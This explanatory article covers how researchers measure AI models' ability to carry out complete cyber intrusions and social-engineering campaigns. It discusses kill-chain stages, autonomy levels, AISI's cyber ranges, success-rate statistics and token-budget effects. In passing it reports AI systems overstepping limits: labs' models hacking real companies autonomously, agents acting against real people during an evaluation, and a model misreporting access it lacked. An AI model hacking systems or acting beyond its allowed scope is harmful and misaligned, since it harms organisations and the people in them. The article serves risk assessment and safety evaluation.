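# Can AI systems carry out a complete cyber intrusion or social-engineering campaign, and how is that measured?

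## What an end-to-end attack is and how AI systems are tested on it

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, extort money or disrupt its work. Social engineering is deceiving people, by message, phone or video, into giving an attacker something useful, such as a password or a payment. Criminals and intelligence services have long combined the two. Researchers now study how much of this work a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do. In particular, they study whether a model can complete an end-to-end attack, which runs from choosing or researching a target to the final objective without skipping a stage.

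Published findings on whether AI can carry out a complete cyberattack have changed quickly. In February 2024, *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed no end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system outside the laboratory. On 16 November 2026, Google announced that its analysts had found an operation with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. How that case compares with the laboratory results depends on what counts as a stage and how much people did before the software started.

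### The stages of an attack

An attacker wants the customer database of Tarn Valley Foods, an invented food wholesaler with 300 employees, a public ordering website and a payroll server.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the company's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The next step is initial access, the first entry into the target's systems, through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived person. If the attacker gets in through a flaw in the ordering website, they reach only one web server with little of value on it. They secure a way to return, look for stored passwords, gain administrator rights (privilege escalation) and then spread to other machines in the same network (lateral movement). After several machines, they reach the database and copy it out. They must do all of this without setting off an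 alarm that someone acts on.

Security analysts have drawn up several standard lists of these stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), a Lockheed Martin paper first circulated in 2011, borrowed the term "kill chain" from American military targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14 stages, which DFRLab combined into five. Because the lists divide the same process differently, a claim that a model "completed the full chain" means little unless the reader knows which list was used. Real attackers also follow a less tidy order than the lists suggest, as the University of Tulsa's *Understanding the Stages of the Cyber Kill Chain* points out. At Tarn Valley,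 the attacker would probably return to reconnaissance after gaining access to each new machine.

A social-engineering campaign against the same company also has stages. The attacker reads what employees have posted online, chooses a payroll clerk as the target, and invents a pretext, which is a false identity and story meant to win the clerk's cooperation. The attacker then makes contact, perhaps by spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one person using facts about them. If the clerk replies with a question or wants to talk on the phone, the attacker has to keep up the story in real time. A follow-up may ask for more or just keep the clerk from reporting anything. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* classes work like following leads about a person, choosing which details to use, and carrying on the conversation as open-ended, with fuzzier criteria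 for success than a narrow technical skill has. That also makes it hard to grade automatically.

The two sequences join at initial access. If the clerk gives up a password, the attacker can enter Tarn Valley's network without using the flaw in the website. Hutchins and colleagues include this route in their exploitation stage, which covers attackers who exploit "the users themselves". But a social-engineering campaign can also reach its objective without any access to the network, for instance if the clerk pays a false invoice. A test that covers only the machines therefore misses a common way into networks, as well as campaigns that succeed through deception alone.

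### Four degrees of autonomy

An attacker can use AI at every stage and still do all the steering. In July 2026 Defense One (2026) reported findings from the security company Check Point that hackers had by then used AI in some form at each stage of an attack, from identifying targets to stealing data. An executive added that this did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. So the stages covered and the degree of autonomy need separate accounts. Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

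- **The model advises.** A person asks it to interpret what they have found out about Tarn Valley's website, then does everything by hand.
- **The model acts and a human approves each stage.** The model operates the tools, but it stops after reconnaissance, and again after initial access, until someone tells it to go on.
- **A human sets only the aim.** Someone names Tarn Valley and the customer database, and the model picks the route. That person can still look in, correct it or call it off.
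- **No human takes part after launch.** The system runs unattended, and may choose Tarn Valley itself from among thousands of possible targets.

Other scales make similar distinctions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written for organisations that deploy AI agents, has separate levels for agents that only make suggestions, agents that act under human supervision, and agents that pursue human-defined goals on their own within fixed limits. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

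That separation matters when interpreting accounts of real attacks. A human may have approved every stage out of caution when the model might have managed alone. Someone can also let a weak model run unattended and accomplish nothing. In some cases, though, the model clearly needed a human. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which the model regularly reported access it did not have, so the operators had to come back and check whether stolen passwords worked.

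The number of techniques an attacker uses doesn't show how autonomous the attack was either. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that the same campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, although it received the maximum risk score. The campaign stood out because an AI agent ran its stages in sequence, and MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for that.

Academic researchers mostly build systems at the high end of the autonomy scale. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classified 47 offensive AI systems and found that they largely operate without human approval. Most laboratory results therefore come from models that were given a goal and then worked alone, which is not how most attackers used models until recently.

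### Six kinds of evidence

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string. The string proves success, so grading is easy and exact. A large set of these tasks measures separate skills well but the ability to carry out a whole attack poorly. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI institute, said that these puzzles usually lack operating systems other than Linux, networks in which some machines cannot reach others, substantial false trails and realistic monitoring. Solutions to public puzzles also circulate online, so a model's training data may contain the answers.

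A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack sequence. It can show whether the model links one step to the next, goes back when a route fails, and uses what it learned on one machine against another, but only for the network and starting point that the designers chose. Ghanem said in answer to a question that the institute's own ranges started with the attacker already having initial access and did not test whether a model could deceive users. They therefore did not test the point where the two halves of the Tarn Valley attack join.

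Trials on human subjects fill part of that gap. Researchers send people AI-written messages, or have an AI system talk to them, and count how many click, reply or hand something over. These trials measure whether the deception works on those people in that setting, but not whether the model could use a password it obtained to take control of a network. Ghanem's team had cut back on such trials because it considered the risk already well evidenced.

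An uplift study measures how much a model improves an attacker's success, speed or cost, compared with the same attacker working without it. It can show who benefits and by how much, but not what the model would do alone. Early uplift studies were tiny. DFRLab's June 2023 study had four participants, who used either ChatGPT or a search engine.

The remaining two kinds come from outside the laboratory. In a threat-intelligence report, a company that monitors networks or user accounts describes what real attackers did. Unlike in a range, the targets and consequences are real. But investigators reconstruct events from traces, so they miss attacks that left none. Defense One noted that in most of Check Point's cases, the AI model's role came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring rather than the victim's defences. A careful attacker with a privately run model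 might never appear in such a report. Failed attempts seldom appear either, so these reports give no success rate.

Incident reports describe events that nobody planned as an attack. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) covered several in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks by their systems. Such an incident is strong evidence that a model is capable of what it did, because nobody set up the victim to suit a test. It is also evidence about propensity, which is how often a model does something without being told to. But a single incident can't establish that rate, and the account usually comes from the company whose model caused it.

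### Four questions for every case

Results from such different sources are hard to line up. Four questions make the comparison possible.

- **Which stages did the attack cover?** A model that starts with a working password for Tarn Valley and ends in control of the network has done a great deal, but it has not shown that it could get the password.
- **What did humans supply?** They may have chosen the target, provided the entry, rented the servers or built the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, a better scaffold brought a weaker model close to the strongest one.
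- **How well was the target defended?** Old software with nobody watching is one thing, and a patched network with monitoring and staff who respond is another.
- **How often did the attack succeed, and at what cost?** Cost includes money, time and the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt.

The scoring rule can hide how often a model fails. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI scores its cyber ranges by whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass such a test about 81% of the time. This measure is sensible if the attacker can retry freely, but misleading if the first failure alerts the victim.

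### The arithmetic of long chains

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their model that one working countermeasure stops an attack, because the attacker must get through every stage. For the same reason, even occasional failures at individual steps make a complete attack less likely. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. If the attacker gets up to k tries at each step, and each try succeeds with probability q, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table uses 32 steps, the length of the UK institute's best-known range.

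| Success per try | Tries per step | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 1 | 99% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | about 1 in 12.6 million |
| 60% | 3 | 93.6% | 12% |
| 60% | 5 | 99% | 72% |

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack. This is one reason a model can look harmless on a cyber range while its successor, only somewhat better at each step, can finish it. Retries can also make up for a lack of skill. A mediocre attacker with five tries at each step does about as well as an excellent one with a single try. An attacker can also improve the odds by targeting many companies. If the chance of breaching each company is 19%, the chance of breaching at least one of ten similar companies is about 88%.

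Real attacks do not obey the formula, for several reasons that pull in different directions.

Some steps are much harder than others. Suppose 31 of the 32 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds only 20% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 19% of the time, the same as if every step succeeded 95% of the time, but the way to improve it is different. Ten tries at the one hard step would raise the total to about 87%. An average score over all the steps does not show which of these two situations a model is in.

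The formula also assumes a single route, but a company network usually offers several, and an agent that reaches a dead end on one can backtrack and try another. That makes completion likelier than the table suggests. However, repeated tries help much less than the table suggests if they all fail for the same reason, such as a gap in the model's knowledge. Some errors also lower the odds of success at every later step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that lose track of the state of the operation or cannot recover from simple mistakes, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* names planning errors and lost context as the main ways offensive systems fail.

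The formula's most serious omission is detection, which can end the run. The attacker with a 60% chance per try and three tries per step finishes 12% of the time. If each failed try also carries a 10% chance of alerting someone at Tarn Valley who shuts the attack down, the completion rate drops below 3%. Retries, which seemed to carry almost no risk, are now the main danger to the attacker. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. When they added decoy machines and host defences to their simulated networks, the agents set off the decoys and left warning signs behind. A completion rate from a range without defenders therefore doesn't predict the rate on a range that has them, even when the machines are otherwise identical.

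### Whether the question is settled

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in August, tested 18 models against a live, defended test network and found that one, Claude Mythos, could complete the full attack, even when it started outside the network with no password. Booz Allen concluded that autonomous offensive cyber "has arrived", citing this result and the July incident in which an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CyberScoop points out that Booz Allen sells AI security tools, so the firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument does not depend on the firm's motives, though, because it rests on a completed attack in a controlled setting and another on a real company, which is the evidence a sceptic would have asked for two years earlier.

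Skeptics reply that people did the preparation or that the targets were undefended. In the spring of 2026, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Its typical case was a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one capable operator relied heavily on AI but directed every stage. Testers have also been cautious about their own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the model had completed the institute's 32-step range. But it warned that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In June, Liu and colleagues judged the systems they tested "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

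Other critics accept the incidents but object to what others infer from them. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning that AI agents could soon take over the entire internet, which is a much larger claim than that a model can breach one company. He rejects it because it does not explain how the agents would persist there or escape law enforcement.

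Calling end-to-end AI attacks "largely aspirational" is now outdated. A single completed attack is enough to prove that one is possible, and more than one was completed in the summer and autumn of 2026. Judging whether Tarn Valley, if competently run, should expect to lose its database requires success rates over a known number of attempts against documented defences. Reports from the field almost never include this information.

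The need for human preparation does little to limit the number of victims, because a skilled group that builds a scaffold once can use it against thousands of companies. It does limit who can mount the attack, at least until the scaffold circulates freely. Otto reported that by November Google had already seen attackers using open-source frameworks of this kind against an aerospace organisation in the United States and against targets across Asia.

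## The UK AI Security Institute's two simulated networks

In the spring of 2026, AISI was testing whether models could carry out complete attacks on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial site where computers control physical equipment. AISI has run The Last Ones with models released between August 2024 and July 2026, so this one test covers almost two years of progress.

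### How the ranges work

The Last Ones has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, which are sections of a network that a router can separate. AISI gives the agent a place on the network and an objective, but no passwords, then leaves it to work alone. According to The Decoder, the agent has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. At Tarn Valley Foods, the equivalent would be an attacker who has connected a computer to the office network but does not have anyone's login. The range therefore covers reconnaissance inside the network, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective. It does not cover choosing a target, first getting into the network or deceiving staff.

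AISI's designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them in sequence, so at least one route to the end exists. They divided that route into 32 steps and marked some as named milestones. Cooling Tower has seven steps. For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed at a given token budget and the number of runs that reach the end. The average gives partial credit, so the range was informative even when no model could finish it.

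However, some steps take much longer than others. In AISI's paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates a human expert would need for the whole attack. If the run took the steps in order, the first 22 would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48 minutes each.

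The estimate of how long the 32 steps would take a human has also changed, from 14 hours in the paper to 20 hours in AISI's April post on Claude Mythos Preview. AISI has used the 20-hour figure since. A statement such as "the model did 20 hours of expert work" could therefore be off by about a third because of uncertainty in the human estimate alone.

### From two steps to a complete attack

With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Larger budgets raise these scores considerably, and with 100 million tokens Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Cooling Tower was much harder for the models of that period. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third.

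In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. Since each complete run took 32 steps, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. That is only about two more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos's lead came from the three complete runs.

Mythos did not finish Cooling Tower at first. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section and never properly attempted the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was weak at industrial attacks. AISI then received a later saved version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

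The underlying improvement may have been small. By the formula for long chains, if all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would require 96.3% success per step, and a 60% rate would require 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the number of completed attacks. For the seven steps of Cooling Tower, a 30% completion rate corresponds to only 84% success per step, so its steps are much harder than those of the longer range.

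The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result as 2 completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gave 3 in 10. In that post, AISI attributes the change in the Mythos figure to the newer checkpoint but does not explain the change in GPT-5.5's. AISI may have run a new set of attempts or scored one of the old ones differently. The discrepancy matters little because a difference of one run in ten could easily be due to chance.

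### What ten attempts can establish

Estimating how often a model will finish a range takes many more runs than AISI has published for any model.

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more completions would occur in only about 2.5% of sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The table uses the same method, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, for the other results.

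| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
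| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The two intervals for Mythos on The Last Ones overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine completions in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the six completions alone are not enough to establish one. AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

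Repeated failures are also weak evidence that a model can't finish the range. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Some of the models that never solved The Last Ones may therefore have been able to.

All the runs on a range use the same network with the same planted weaknesses, so the intervals describe only how consistently a model performs there. The model might do much better or much worse on a different company's network, and more attempts on the same range would not remove that uncertainty. Because AISI had only two ranges, it had very little information about how performance varies between networks, and it left the ranges out of its estimates of the trend in task length.

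### Models that anyone can download

Mythos and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested, are closed models that people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

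The estimated lag depends on the kind of test. On AISI's separate skill tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did better on single skills, where it matched Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the strongest models at cyber tasks even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on complete attacks is therefore longer than the headline figure.

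AISI has few ranges and many skill tasks, so it treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence. It also notes that the cause of a stalled run is unclear, since the model may lack the skill for one step or may lose track of a long operation.

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help little if the model always got stuck at the same place. The cost of model usage is probably not why the samples are small, since 42 runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $3,600.

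AISI's comparison covered models available by June. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would release the weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had finished it by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

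Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Its one completion suggests a shorter lag, since it was released just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The average is the safer guide, because the confidence interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 45% with 1 success in 10 attempts.

The joint assessment also reports results on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. A model can therefore finish The Last Ones without being able to write exploits of that difficulty. Finishing the range seems to require patience and the ability to link many moderately hard steps, which would also be enough against many poorly maintained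 company networks.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no defenders and that triggering alerts carried no penalty. In its report on Kimi K3, CAISI added that the attack path had been planted. A real company's network may have no such path, and an agent may spend days looking for one.

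Anthropic had described Mythos as a "leap" in cyber skills and started Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million that let selected organisations use the model to secure important software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's first figures for The Last Ones, 3 of 10 for Mythos and 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, were consistent with the skeptics' view.

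Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and traced part of the disagreement to a mix-up between two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while Glasswing participants received a considerably stronger version in April. Several of the tests first used to compare the model with GPT-5.5 were also so nearly solved that they could no longer distinguish the two.

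Epoch AI then combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the April version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. The index is also not an independent check on AISI's findings, because it includes The Last Ones, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos improved most.

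Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working means of attack. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding unknown flaws, but the evidence for that is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners on the code, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

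The skeptics were right about the early checkpoint and have a reasonable case on finding flaws, but the evidence on exploit development is against them. The quiet launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence for either side, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that AISI and CAISI switch off for their tests. Whether Mythos was exceptional at complete attacks soon mattered less, because several other models had finished The Last Ones by August.

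### A harder network: Zero Energy

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one evaluation acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented the first results from the institute's hardest range so far.

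Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the defences, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or flags suspicious activity. The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, and AISI told them only this objective.

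GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. A dozen runs are informative when the results are this uniform: the 95% confidence interval for the success rate after 12 successes in 12 runs starts at about 74%. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

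AISI also found it striking that the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by finding weaknesses planted for it.

The result shows that AI agents can do more than follow a prepared trail. It is weaker evidence on whether they can break in from outside, because a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold, much as on The Last Ones. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

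The defences were also less complete than those AISI had promised in April. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched for an intrusion or responded to one. AISI had switched off one Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September onward. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services and no real users. That gives an attacker less to search through but fewer mistakes to exploit, so a real company of the same size could be easier or harder to breach.

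Other tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's success depends heavily on the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on the company's own end-to-end attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate suite built on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of those in the top class.

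## How token budgets, task length and rule-breaking change the score

AISI has too few cyber ranges to estimate a trend from them, so it tracks how fast models improve with its narrow task suite. The suite has 96 capture-the-flag tasks that each test a particular skill, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI summarizes a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model's horizon can be several times longer or shorter depending on how many tokens the testers allow and how they score runs in which the model broke the rules.

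### How testers compute a time horizon

AISI first gives every task a length, meaning the time a cyber expert would need for it. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates the success rate to task length. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks. The usual curve is logistic:

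ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here t is the task's length, p is the chance of success, and a and b come from the fit. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t = 2^((a − ln 4)/b).

AISI's own example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Given 2.5 million tokens per task, the model should succeed in four out of five attempts at tasks that would occupy an expert for 16 minutes, provided that these resemble the tasks in the suite. The 16 minutes are the expert's working time, and the model may take more or less. Nor is 16 minutes a hard limit, because the curve falls gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length halves the model's odds of success:

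| Task length for an expert | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of over an hour, so two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate. A horizon also applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite. Because the suite tests skills separately, a 16-minute horizon does not mean that the model could carry out 16 minutes' worth of an intrusion at Tarn Valley.

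### How fast horizons have grown

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the 50% horizon was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed one hour by the middle of 2025. This implied a doubling time of roughly eight months, which AISI described as an upper bound. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the later one. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

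Other researchers found similar rates. Peters (2025) estimated a doubling time of about five months in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a self-described rough research note. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024. METR's results imply 4.2 months for software engineering.

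These researchers agree much less about how long the horizon is. In July 2025, Peters found that the best models solved six-minute tasks half the time, while AISI's figure was already over an hour. The rate of growth is less sensitive to how testers measure human time. If they overestimate every task's length twofold, the measured horizon doubles but its doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length distorts the rate, and AISI has the fewest human timings for its longest tasks.

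### Why the newest models outgrew the suite

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above both of AISI's trend lines in April 2026, but AISI could not say precisely how far. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks that it fails at least a fifth of the time. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. With almost no failures to fit the curve to, its upper end is guesswork. Six tasks are also a small sample, and another six of the same length might have been harder or easier.

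AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what the models can do, but without the cap their success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. METR has a similar problem, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged set of software tasks it released in January, still had few that were hard enough for the latest models.

On Irregular's narrow challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It averaged 52% in evasion (avoiding detection), almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A trend based on the skills with perfect scores therefore leaves out evasion, which matters greatly against a monitored network.

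### What a larger budget buys

Until late 2025, raising the token limit usually increased the cost more than the score, because agents lost track of what they were doing in long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests by AISI and Irregular of whether this was still true for models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one round of acting and seeing the result. Both condensed the earlier parts of long runs so that the model could continue past the limit of what it can read at once. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

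The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

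AISI found the same pattern on its cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million raised performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The 59% is a relative gain, about the same size as Opus 4.6's on The Last Ones. The operator only had to raise the token limit, which took no particular skill.

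McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, qualified the finding about plateaus. They compared each model's score at the token cap with its score at half the cap. All ten models they examined on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it could get no further and Mythos when it was already completing most of the steps. The threshold for "still improving" was only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so models that had not levelled off may not have had large gains left to make.

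More tokens do not help on every task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the score rose by only 0.3 points. AISI suspects the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works.

### How budget and task length interact

Tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) identified the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary widely.

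A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured horizon. For the best models, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks.

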